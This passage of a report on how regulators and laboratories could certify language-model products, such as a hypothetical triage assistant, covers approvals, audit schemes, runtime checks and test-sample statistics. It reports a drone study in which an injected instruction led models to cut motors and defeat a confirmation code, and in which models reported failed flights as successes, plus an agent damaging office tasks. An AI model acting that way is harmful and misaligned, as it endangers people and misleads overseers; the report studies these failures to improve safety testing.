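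A missed symptom is harder to contain. When a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. But if the patient mentions feeling shaky while talking about lunch and the Conversation Service fails to record it, nothing triggers the lock. Innolitics also considers the language model's main risk to be failing to extract the right facts and pass them on.

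Stanford researchers tested a predecessor of the product, a voice assistant for insulin, in a randomised trial from March 2021 to December 2022 and published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023. But UpDoc first presented its language model technology to the public in January 2024, and the cleared product may differ a good deal from the assistant in the trial. The trial should therefore not be counted as a test of the cleared configuration.

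The FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan, which lets UpDoc make certain changes without a new submission. The plan covers default values, insulin products, dosing features, the user interface and ways of entering data. Each change must pass all of the company's software tests, and data imported from a new source must match manually entered values exactly.

Requiring a 100% pass rate makes sense for a calculator, but it is a much weaker test for a language model. A model that misunderstands one conversation in 200 has about a 61% chance of completing 100 test conversations without an error. None of the categories listed in the plan refers to replacing the language model or editing its prompts. The plan lets UpDoc add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin to the interface and the patient instructions. If patients may then also speak to the app in Mandarin, somebody should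 measure how often it misunderstands them.

### Later medical approvals

South Korea has the clearest example of a direct performance test. Kim (2026), in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*, reports that the country's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety approved M4CXR as a class 3 device in June 2026. M4CXR uses generative AI to draft chest X-ray reports covering 41 types of findings. Its manufacturer, Deepnoid, ran a trial on existing images from several hospitals, comparing misdiagnosis rates in the product's drafts and in radiologists' reports. The company found the product "non-inferior" overall and in every hospital, age group and clinical setting it examined, including emergency care.

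Non-inferior means that the product's error rate exceeds the radiologists' by no more than a margin, which the researchers should fix in advance. This criterion comes close to specifying both a measurand and an acceptance criterion. But the article gives neither the error rates nor the margin, and the margin largely determines how demanding the test is. If radiologists misdiagnose 5% of images, a product with an error rate above 6% would fail with a margin of one percentage point, but with a margin of five points, a product that errs almost twice as often as the radiologists could pass.

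The Korean ministry had published a guideline for reviewing generative AI devices in January 2025. It has separate criteria for products that contain a medical foundation model and products that only use one, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's bulletin *식약처, 세계 최초 생성형 인공지능 의료기기 허가·심사 가이드라인 발표* (2025). Even so, researchers in Korea have measured the same kind of product in different ways. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a study of another report-writing model, KARA-CXR, by Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital. They asked seven chest radiologists whether each draft was clinically acceptable, without using reference reports, and found the drafts about as acceptable as radiologists' own reports. A buyer can't rank the two products from these studies, because a rate of misdiagnosis can't be compared with a rate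 of acceptable reports.

In Europe, a notified body has certified software that writes clinical notes. Tandem Health's *Tandem’s AI Scribe is the first in Europe to reach EU MDR* announces a class IIa certificate for a product that drafts a note from a spoken consultation, which a clinician must approve before it enters the record. The company's Coding Assistant, which proposes diagnosis and procedure codes, had already received a certificate of the same class in February 2026. The announcement gives no test results and doesn't identify the notified body.

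TORTUS, a British product that also uses a language model to write notes from consultations, has had no such review. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from the UK medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), lists it as a self-declared class I device. The UK has its own device rules, so both manufacturers may have classified their products correctly, but a hospital comparing the two should know that an outside body has examined only one.

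These approvals are all for confined tasks in medicine. In hiring and most public services, EU law requires no outside certificate, so a company that wants one has to get it under a management-system standard or through a private scheme.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that a company's management system meets the standard's requirements. Certification does not require anyone to test a product, and the requirements set no limit on a product's error rate.

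Kuch and Kirmes call such certificates the only trust anchor available for opaque models. They reason that if nobody can predict what a model will do, the company can at least control the conditions in which it operates. A good management system monitors whether customers use the product as intended and controls the model's inputs and outputs to some degree, which limits the harm from unpredictable behaviour. For example, the manufacturer of the triage assistant might discover that a hospital had started using it for children and stop that use before anyone was hurt.

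A well-run organisation can still sell an unsafe product. Monitoring helps most when failures are easy to see, and under-triage often isn't. A patient whom the assistant wrongly calls non-urgent may go home after a long wait and die two days later in another hospital. Unless somebody links the two hospitals' records, the manufacturer receives no complaint and has nothing to investigate. It could pass every audit of its procedures while the assistant continued to miss heart attacks.

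The word "only" also seems too strong. Deepnoid compared its product's errors with those of radiologists without having to explain how the model worked. Testers can estimate how often an opaque product fails, much as researchers use drug trials to estimate how often a poorly understood drug causes harm. Kuch and Kirmes wrote before any of these approvals. The lack of standard methods they describe is a reason to develop some and, until then, to require product tests as well as a management-system certificate.

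### Private certificates for AI products

AIUC-1 is a private scheme for AI agents, products that can take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a record. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. The scheme has 51 requirements, according to *axigetik*, an AWS Marketplace listing for a support service. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

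Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 includes product tests. Schellman, the first auditing firm that AIUC authorised, describes the procedure in *What is AIUC-1* (2026). AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's evidence and helps to close them. It then tests the agent for invented facts, data leaks, unsafe actions and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Finally, an auditor such as Schellman reviews the evidence. According to its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British certifier BSI likewise audits only governance, policies and controls. The process usually takes four to eight weeks, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

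Certified companies often publish the number of tests. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* reports more than 2,000 risk scenarios for the company's automation products. According to ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1*, the AIUC-1 scheme also produces pass and fail rates for each category. A buyer should ask for these rates.

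It is less clear what rate is good enough, because Schellman's description gives no numerical pass mark. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry from a provider of customer service agents, describes a process in which the company deals with the vulnerabilities found in testing before it receives the certificate. This suggests that the criterion is whether the company has fixed the known weaknesses, which is useful but does not show that failures are rare. Attack scenarios are also a poor sample of ordinary work. The triage assistant could resist thousands of attempts to extract patient data and still put the woman with the aching jaw in category 4.

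*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security specialist Lenny Zeltser, raises a more basic problem. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. This gives them an incentive to test well, but only for the kinds of harm the policy covers.

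Zeltser also points out that the scheme doesn't define "AI agent" and that the vendor chooses which agent to certify and with which tools and data. He advises buyers to check which model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered. If those differ from what the buyer will use, the certificate doesn't cover the buyer's configuration.

UL, the American product safety company, also published a 69-page document in October 2025 and offers a three-year certificate with annual surveillance, according to AI CERTs' *UL 3115*. The document is meant to supplement product-specific standards across industries, so a triage assistant would probably still need an error limit from another source.

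### What the triage assistant could reuse

These cases show that a language model product can get approval for a narrow purpose when its manufacturer persuades an assessor that the evidence fits that purpose. They don't provide a test method that the next manufacturer can follow. The FDA (2026) evidently still sees the matter as open, since it issued its discussion paper eight months after clearing UpDoc. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) counts 26 questions in it.

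UpDoc's route would be hard to use for the triage assistant, because the assistant's language model proposes the category itself and no separate calculator makes the critical decision. Innolitics lists triage without fixed escalation criteria among the uses that fit this route poorly and may need more clinical evidence. Prof. Valmed is closer to the triage assistant in that its model writes the advice, but nobody else can repeat its evaluation without the scale and pass mark for its safety index.

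Deepnoid's comparison with radiologists looks like the best starting point, because the manufacturer of the triage assistant could run a similar non-inferiority trial against nurses. The manufacturer would still have to choose a margin and convince its notified body that it is reasonable.

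## Defining the product and limiting what the language model decides

A manufacturer that wants to compare its triage assistant with nurses must first stop changing the assistant. Suppose a laboratory tests the assistant on notes about 1,000 urgent patients over two weeks. Halfway through, a developer edits the prompt because the assistant is putting too many patients with sprained ankles at the front of the queue. If the assistant under-triaged 1% of urgent patients with the old prompt and 5% with the new one, the laboratory will report 3%, but the hospital will receive the version that under-triages 5%.

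### The configuration record

A configuration record lists everything that can change the product's answers, in enough detail for a second laboratory to rebuild what the first one tested. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the FDA's discussion paper, names the parts that may change after a product goes on sale. They are the model, the prompts, the retrieval strategy, the guardrails, the user interface and the "orchestration logic", which is the code that decides when each part runs. The settings, data sources and tools belong in the record as well. For the triage assistant, a record might look like this:

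| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Triage assistant 1.4, English version |
| Foundation model | Supplier's name, dated model version, hosting region |
| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 200 tokens, one run per note |
| Prompt | Version 31, full text attached, with hash |
| Data sources | Triage protocol, edition of 1 September 2026, with hash |
| Retrieval | Version of the search software, three passages per note |
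| Tools | Read-only access to laboratory results from the past 12 months |
| Filters and rules | Age check, vital-sign rules 2.0, list of permitted categories |
| Control software | One retry after an error, then a message to triage by hand |
| User interface | Screen version 7, with separate fields for age and vital signs |
| Not known | Supplier's own filters, hardware and numerical precision |

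A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing one comma in the prompt changes the hash, so an assessor can check within seconds that a hospital is running the prompt the laboratory tested.

The model is harder to specify. Suppliers often offer a dated version alongside a label such as "latest", which points to whichever model is newest. A product that calls the label has no fixed configuration. Even a dated version runs on the supplier's machines, behind filters that the manufacturer can't inspect, so the record needs a row for what the manufacturer doesn't know. An assessor may still accept the product, but should know how much depends on the supplier's unverified claims.

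The data sources create a commercial problem because hospitals like to use their own triage protocols. If forty hospitals each load their own, the manufacturer is selling forty configurations but has tested only one. Allowing this under a certificate based on one protocol would be the cheapest option and the hardest to defend. The manufacturer could instead supply the same protocol to every hospital, or test the assistant with a range of protocols and have the certificate state that range.

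### From the intended purpose to acceptance criteria

Assessors also need a precise statement of what the product is for. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests asking applicants which task the system supports, which decision it may influence, what the limits of its operating conditions are and what it should not be used for. The manufacturer of the triage assistant could answer that it proposes one of five categories for patients aged 18 or over, based on a note written in English by a trained triage nurse who has examined the patient. It informs the nurse's decision about how soon a doctor should see that patient. It is not for children, for telephone triage, for use by patients themselves or for deciding who can go home.

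Each phrase helps define the tests. "Aged 18 or over" excludes children from the main test set, and "who has examined the patient" excludes notes typed by a receptionist.

Doctors, nurses and engineers can then go through the statement and work out how a patient could come to harm. Car makers have a comparable procedure in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what the specification recommends as sources of requirements:

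- the functions the system should perform
- the safety requirements assigned to it
- a definition of its possible inputs
- the safety properties it should have
- safety analyses
- weaknesses that come to light in operation

The last item means that the hazard list stays open, so a nurse's complaint in March may become a requirement in April.

Part of the list for the triage assistant might look like this, with percentages chosen only as examples:

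| Hazard | Requirement | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes a heart attack for a stomach upset | Place urgent adults in an urgent category | Category 4 or 5 for at most 2% of urgent patients, in a single run |
| The nurse leaves out the blood pressure | Give no category until the value is there | No category for any incomplete entry |
| The patient is a child | Give no category below the age of 18 | No category for any recorded age under 18 |
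| The reasons include "no heart disease" when the note mentions a stent | Use only facts from the note | A false clinical fact in at most 1% of answers |
| The supplier's service fails | Tell the nurse to triage by hand | Message within 10 seconds in every simulated failure |

Only the criteria for missed emergencies and false facts allow some errors, because only they depend on the model. Ordinary code can enforce the others, as long as the nurse enters age and blood pressure in separate fields. If the age appeared only in the free text, the model would have to find it, and the product might fail to refuse a child because the model missed the age.

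In its discussion paper, the FDA acknowledges that generative products give varied answers but never explains how to write their "design inputs", the written requirements that a device has to meet. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that acceptance criteria should come from these inputs, and says that how to write them should arguably be settled before any discussion of risk and assessment.

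The criticism is fair. According to Hall Render, the FDA envisions manufacturers setting their scoring rules and acceptance criteria in advance, but a manufacturer could do that by writing down whatever limit its product already meets. This gap does little harm for under-triage, which is easy to state as a requirement. It would matter much more for a requirement such as "explain the proposal clearly", which two assessors would probably interpret differently.

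### Use outside the intended purpose

A language model will also answer questions that its manufacturer never planned for. After getting a sensible triage category for the woman with the aching jaw, a nurse may type, "Can I give her aspirin while she waits?" If the assistant answers, it is giving treatment advice, which tests of triage categories don't cover.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) gave two general-purpose models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, the FDA's criteria for decision support that does not count as a medical device, and told the models to stay within them. The models did so when the questions concerned preventive care, but in emergencies they often gave specific, device-like advice. Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But an instruction in a prompt only changes how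 likely an answer is, so testers would still have to measure how often the model fails to follow it.

A disclaimer in the manual doesn't solve the problem either. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a question about aspirin is easy to foresee. Hall Render advises companies to consider realistic outputs and user interactions, as well as the stated purpose, when assessing whether a product is a medical device. The FDA is also asking how to treat conversations that move from information to instructions over several turns. The manufacturer could test whether the triage assistant refuses thousands of questions like the one about aspirin, or it could remove the chat box.

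### The FDA's risk grid

FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, suggests rating the risk of each generative function on two axes: its activity and the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which ranges from limited to severe. Lenz lists the four levels of activity as non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, a health risk score would be purely informational.

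The triage assistant belongs in the action-directing, severe part of the grid because it proposes a category for a particular patient, and a wrong category can lead to death. If the software moved the patient in the queue itself and the nurse could only reverse the move, it would be taking action under supervision. A version that only displayed a page of the protocol would probably be non-directive, though a wrong page could still do serious harm.

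The manufacturer could not lower the activity level by rewording the proposal. Hall Render explains that the FDA treats an output as more directive the more specific, personal or action-oriented it is, even without words such as "recommend" or "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the output less directive. For functions that escalate care, the FDA is also considering both under-triage and over-triage, since repeated over-triage can make staff trust the product less.

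Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, the standard for risk management of medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As a function becomes more autonomous, people oversee it less, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. But activity is only a rough substitute for probability, because two assistants that both propose categories to nurses could differ tenfold in how often they under-triage.

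Risk also depends on who uses the product. If a hospital put the assistant on a screen in the waiting room, the activity and the severity would stay the same, but patients would overlook more of its mistakes than nurses do. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that functions for patients may need stronger controls for this reason.

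Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't describe the scrutiny it would expect for each region of the grid, or how the regions correspond to the existing device classes I to III. A manufacturer can therefore use the grid to work out that its product is risky, but not which tests would be enough. For now, the grid is more useful in design, because the manufacturer can lower a function's risk by giving the model less to decide.

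### Giving the model less to decide

The simplest limit is on the output. Before selecting each token, the software can set the probability of every token that is not part of a permitted answer to zero, so the model can only produce one of the five categories. This rules out answers such as "Category 4, but reassess at once if the pain returns" and lets the laboratory score categories with a plain comparison instead of a grader. The category can still be wrong, and the output cannot indicate doubt unless the manufacturer adds a sixth option such as "unable to propose". The reasons remain free text that somebody has to check, unless the software replaces them with phrases copied from the nurse's note.

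The manufacturer can also restrict the model's sources, as the maker of Prof. Valmed did. If the model must cite a passage in the approved protocol for every reason it gives, a tester can check each reason against a known page instead of the whole medical literature, and can easily detect invented guidelines. The software may still retrieve the passage on indigestion when the relevant one is on chest pain, or the model may misread the right passage. The model's training also still influences its answers.

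Deterministic calculation takes more decisions away from the language model. UpDoc almost certainly calculates insulin doses this way, and the triage assistant could do something similar with vital signs. Ordinary code could require category 2 or higher whenever the systolic blood pressure is below 90, then apply either the rule's category or the model's, whichever is more urgent. A tester needs to check 89, 90 and 91 only once each. The rule would over-triage some patients, such as healthy people whose blood pressure is always low.

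The patients such rules don't catch are the difficult ones. Suppose the rules correctly place 60 out of 100 urgent patients regardless of the model's output, and the finished product under-triages 2 of the 100. Both of those patients must be among the other 40, so the product under-triages 5% of the patients whose triage depends on the model. The woman with the aching jaw is in this group if her pulse and blood pressure are normal. The manufacturer should therefore report the group's error rate separately.

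A runtime check examines each output while the product is in use and blocks it if it breaks a rule. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, tested such checks on drones commanded by language models. A server between the model and the autopilot compared every command with fixed limits on altitude, speed and location. In 110 simulated trials designed to make the aircraft cross a forbidden boundary, the models refused 48 times, the server blocked the command in the other 62, and no aircraft left its zone.

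Another of their safeguards failed. Before a dangerous command, such as cutting the motors, the server required the model to return a one-time code as confirmation. When the researchers planted an instruction in the model's input to cut the motors, a model that followed it also returned the code, and the simulated aircraft's motors stopped. The models also reported 62 of 124 failed flights as successes, in some cases because the server had sent them a misleading message.

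The boundary check worked because it compared the commands with fixed limits that the model couldn't change. Asking the triage assistant "are you sure?" would be more like the confirmation code. But a hospital can't build a boundary check for all of triage, because no instrument measures how urgently a patient needs care in the way a computer can calculate whether a destination lies inside a fence. If a simple program could determine urgency, the hospital wouldn't need a language model. Runtime checks can therefore cover only parts of the task, such as low blood pressure or missing data, and the laboratory has to test the checks too. Ramos Silva and Burke found several defects in their safety layer, including a ceiling check that could have hidden a breach of the boundary.

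Manufacturers most readily invoke human confirmation as the limit on what the model decides. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and wants that person to have a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system. It would, however, let aviation companies use some AI tools without qualifying them (formally showing that the tool is fit for its purpose) if somebody fully and independently verifies the output. A nurse who reads the assistant's proposed category before forming an opinion is not independent in this sense, though one who chooses a category before seeing the assistant's comes closer. In both cases, every test is still needed until somebody has measured how often nurses catch wrong proposals.

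### When the model and the check fail on the same patients

Multiplying the failure rates of successive safeguards can give a misleading estimate of how many errors go uncaught. Suppose the model proposes a wrong category for 1% of notes. The manufacturer adds a check and tests it by planting wrong categories in a random sample of notes, and the check misses 2% of the planted errors. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.02%, or 20 uncaught errors in 100,000 notes.

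That result is correct only if the check's misses have nothing to do with how hard a note is for the model. Let *e* be the probability that the model errs on a given note, and *m* the probability that the check would miss an error on that note. The share of notes with an uncaught error is the average of *e* × *m*, assuming that chance affects the two separately on any one note. That average equals

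mean(e) × mean(m) + Cov(e, m)

The covariance, Cov(*e*, *m*), is positive when the model and the check tend to fail on the same notes. The table shows its effect if one note in ten is hard. In every row, the model makes errors on 1% of all notes and the check misses 2% of planted errors.

| Situation | Model errors, easy / hard notes | Errors the check misses, easy / hard notes | Uncaught errors per 100,000 notes |
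|---|---|---|---|
| Check equally good on all notes | 0.5% / 5.5% | 2% / 2% | 20 |
| Check worse on hard notes | 0.5% / 5.5% | 1% / 11% | 65 |
| Both fail only on hard notes | 0% / 10% | 0% / 20% | 200 |

In the worst case the check is blind on exactly the notes that the model gets wrong, and all 1,000 errors get through.

In triage, the model and its checks will very likely miss some of the same cases. The note about the woman with the aching jaw misleads the model because it reads like a stomach upset. Her vital signs are normal, so a rule based on them would not flag her. The nurse who wrote the note may also have suspected a stomach upset at first. A second language model would probably not help much as a check, since both models will have learned from similar text.

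The manufacturer can avoid the problem by testing the check on errors the model actually makes in a representative sample of notes. The 2% would then be the share of real errors that get through, and multiplying would be correct. This takes more work, because a model that errs on 1% of notes produces only ten errors in a thousand notes.

### Proofs about the surrounding code

A manufacturer can sometimes replace tests of the ordinary code around the model with a mathematical proof. This used to be far too expensive for most products. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic (2026) reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that, in a project with the company Theorem, its model Claude has written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs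 it found.

At these prices, the manufacturer of the triage assistant could plausibly prove that the screen never shows a category outside the permitted list, that the blood pressure rule always overrides a less urgent proposal, and that the software logs every proposal. An assessor could then drop most of the corresponding tests, but would still have to confirm that the hospital runs the code covered by the proof and that the manufacturer proved the right property. For example, a proof that every blood pressure below 90 leads to category 2 or higher doesn't show that 90 is the right threshold or that the nurse typed the right number.

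Such proofs also don't show whether the model recognises a heart attack. Proving that would require a formal definition of "needs urgent care" that applies to any note a nurse might write, and no such definition exists.

### What aviation and functional-safety rules allow

Aviation engineers call the combination of a complex function and a simple monitor "run-time assurance". The monitor has to meet the safety requirements, so the function it monitors can be one that nobody knows how to verify. In the standard ASTM F3269, the monitor also switches control to a recovery function when a limit is about to be broken. For the triage assistant, the recovery function would be the nurse triaging by hand.

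Most of EASA's rules for AI in aviation are still drafts. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, dates from November 2025 and would set detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA expects to add generative models later. The comment period closed in March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

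EASA's guidance has moved faster. In June 2026, EASA published a draft of the third issue of its concept paper on AI (EASA, 2026) and took comments until 12 August. According to Ramos Silva and Burke, the draft treats a general-purpose large language model as an off-the-shelf component because the user can't control how the supplier designed it. It limits such components to development assurance level D at most, the lowest level that carries any objectives, and does not allow them to contribute to any hazard worse than a slight degradation. The concept paper is not binding, but EASA has already applied its first two issues to certification projects through special conditions, so the draft may have practical effects before it becomes a rule.

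The other documents offer less on language models:

- ED-324/ARP6983 is a joint standard by EUROCAE and SAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aviation. According to Ramos Silva and Burke, its first issue covers only supervised machine learning that does not change in service. In a 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026. The target on EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, is now 31 December 2026.
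- ISO/IEC TS 22440 concerns functional safety, the field that deals with safety functions such as emergency stops. It builds on a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. BSI describes the new series as applicable to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. Language models are therefore within its scope, though it is still in development. The comment period on the draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.
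- ISO/PAS 8800 has been available since December 2024 and applies to series-production road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) focuses on machine learning in general and leaves out the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks.

Only EASA's draft addresses language models directly, and it allows them to do very little. None of these rules applies to hospitals, but the triage assistant would fail the draft's test because a missed heart attack is far worse than a slight degradation.

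The assistant might pass if it were redesigned so that the nurse chose a category first and the software used the model's proposal only to make that category more urgent. If the model missed an emergency, the patient would wait no longer than without the assistant, provided that the assistant didn't make the nurse less careful and that false alarms didn't put too many other patients ahead. A manufacturer that wants the assistant to propose the category first has to show by testing that the model is rarely wrong.

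## How many test cases a failure limit requires

Suppose a laboratory tests the triage assistant on notes about 50 urgent patients, and the assistant puts all of them in an urgent category. An assistant that under-triages 2% of urgent patients would get the same result in more than a third of such tests. The laboratory therefore has to work out before testing how many cases it needs to tell an assistant that meets the failure limit from one that doesn't.

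### The zero-failure formula

The simplest test plan allows no failures. Let *p* be the limit on the failure rate and *n* the number of cases. An assistant whose true failure rate is exactly *p* gets one case right with probability 1 − *p*. If the cases are independent, it gets all *n* right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The laboratory wants this probability to be at most α, the risk it accepts of passing an assistant at the limit. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ α and solving for *n* gives

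n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

The laboratory rounds the result up. An α of 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence.

| Limit on the failure rate | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so dividing 3 by the failure limit gives a quick estimate of the number of test cases required. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the method to papers from 1934 and 1983.

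"95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a failure-free test would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). It does not mean that the assistant has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

Only urgent patients count as cases here, so if they make up a tenth of arrivals, the laboratory has to review about 2,990 consecutive patients to find 299. A hospital with 10,000 urgent patients a year could have 100 of them under-triaged and still meet the 1% limit.

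*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) applies this calculation to a language model that reads inputs of about 43,700 events each. Because errors within one input may be related, the researchers count each input as a single case, which the model passes only if it reads every event correctly. Before the run, they fix the random seeds that generate the inputs. With 299 inputs, the model must pass every one to support a claim of 99% reliability. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 inputs.

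### The risk of failing a good product

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, distinguish the risk of accepting a bad system from the risk of rejecting a good one. The zero-failure formula controls only the first risk. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has about a 22% chance (0.995^299) of completing 299 cases without a failure, so the test would probably reject it.

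Allowing some failures in a larger sample is fairer to the manufacturer. To permit up to *c* failures, the laboratory picks a sample size at which an assistant whose failure rate equals the limit has at most a 5% chance of failing *c* times or fewer. It calculates that chance by adding the probabilities of 0 through *c* failures. All the plans below meet the 5% condition for a 1% limit.

| Urgent cases | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
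|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 57% | over 99% |
| 1,693 | 10 | 77% | over 99% |
| 2,700 | 18 | 91% | over 99% |

In a larger sample, the observed failure rate is usually closer to the true one, so the laboratory can tell 0.5% from 1% more reliably. Every plan in the table gives the hospital at least the same protection, so a certification scheme could let the manufacturer choose how much testing to pay for.

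The manufacturer has to choose a test plan before the test starts. If it could begin with 299 cases and switch to the 473-case plan after seeing one failure, an assistant whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. To allow early stopping or extensions, a certification scheme can use "anytime-valid" bounds, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) does. These bounds hold no matter when the tester stops, but they require more cases. Showing that a new version is better than an old one usually requires even larger samples.

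### Cases that don't come from real use

The formula assumes that the laboratory draws its cases at random from the situations in which people will use the product. Reliability engineers call the distribution of these situations the operational profile. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) requires each test case to be as likely in the test as in real operation. For the triage assistant, this means sampling real urgent patients from the kinds of hospital that will use it, including during night shifts and flu season. Notes that doctors write for the test might contain too many heart attacks with crushing chest pain and too few with an aching jaw.

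Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that zero failures on one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate for another, unless something links the two. She compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The requests in the test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The gap is unsurprising because designers of such sets are trying to imitate attackers, and no random sample of attackers exists.

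A laboratory can partly correct for a test sample with the wrong mix of cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes sorting existing cases into classes and weighting the results by how common each class is in use. Suppose half of the test notes describe unusual presentations and half describe typical ones, and the assistant under-triages 4% of the unusual cases and 0.2% of the typical ones. The raw failure rate is 2.1%. If only a tenth of real urgent patients have unusual presentations, the weighted rate is 0.58%. The correction depends on knowing that one-tenth share accurately, and it can't account for kinds of patients missing from the test.

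### Repeated runs and related cases

A manufacturer with 100 patient notes might test its product on each one 30 times and report 3,000 tests. If it treated the tests as independent and saw no failures, it could claim a failure rate below 0.1%. But repeated tests on the same note tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than tests on notes from 3,000 different patients would.

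Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same case. If ρ is 0, the runs are independent, and if ρ is 1, every run of a case has the same result. With 30 runs and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 3,000 runs provide as much information as about 194 independent cases (3,000 / 15.5). More runs of the same 100 notes would hardly help, because the figure cannot exceed 100 / 0.5 = 200. At temperature 0, most notes get the same answer every time, so ρ would probably be close to 1 and the 3,000 runs would provide little more information than 100 independent cases.

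Kaur warns against putting a figure such as 194 into the zero-failure formula, because the design effect is only an approximation. She recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each case has its own failure probability. If no run fails, however, the laboratory can't estimate ρ from the results and would have to take it from elsewhere. The safe choice is to use the number of patients, 100, as the sample size.

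The same correction applies to notes from the same hospital and to several rewordings of the same note. If the laboratory collects 25 notes from each of 12 hospitals, even a ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4, so the 300 notes are equivalent to about 88 independent cases.

Evaluators have run into this problem in practice. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained simple detectors on eight samples of data, eight times on each sample, and calculated that treating all 64 results as independent would have narrowed its confidence intervals by a median factor of 2.1. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with a harmful answer. Users receive individual answers, but a reader can calculate only the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer, not the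 share of answers that were harmful.

Repeated runs are still useful for finding cases that the product handles unreliably. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), one model acting as an agent did damage in 4 of 16 runs of the same office task, so a single run would have missed the problem three times out of four. Eight runs of another task without a failure were still compatible with a failure rate of up to 37%. But if a laboratory has 3,000 runs to estimate the overall failure rate, it is better to use 3,000 different patients. Repeats make sense when the laboratory can easily do more runs but has few notes with a reliable reference category.

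### Tuning and retesting

If the assistant fails on three notes and a developer rewrites the prompt until it passes them, a second run on the same notes is weak evidence that the assistant has improved. The developer has fitted the assistant to those patients, and it may do no better than before on similar patients outside the set. The laboratory needs new cases for every version it tests.

If a manufacturer can try as often as it likes, an assistant that fails too often can eventually pass by chance, even if each attempt uses fresh cases. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% passes the 299-case plan about 5% of the time, so a manufacturer that submits it ten times has a 40% chance of at least one pass. A certification scheme should therefore require manufacturers to register every attempt, including those with other laboratories.

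### The average and the worst subgroup

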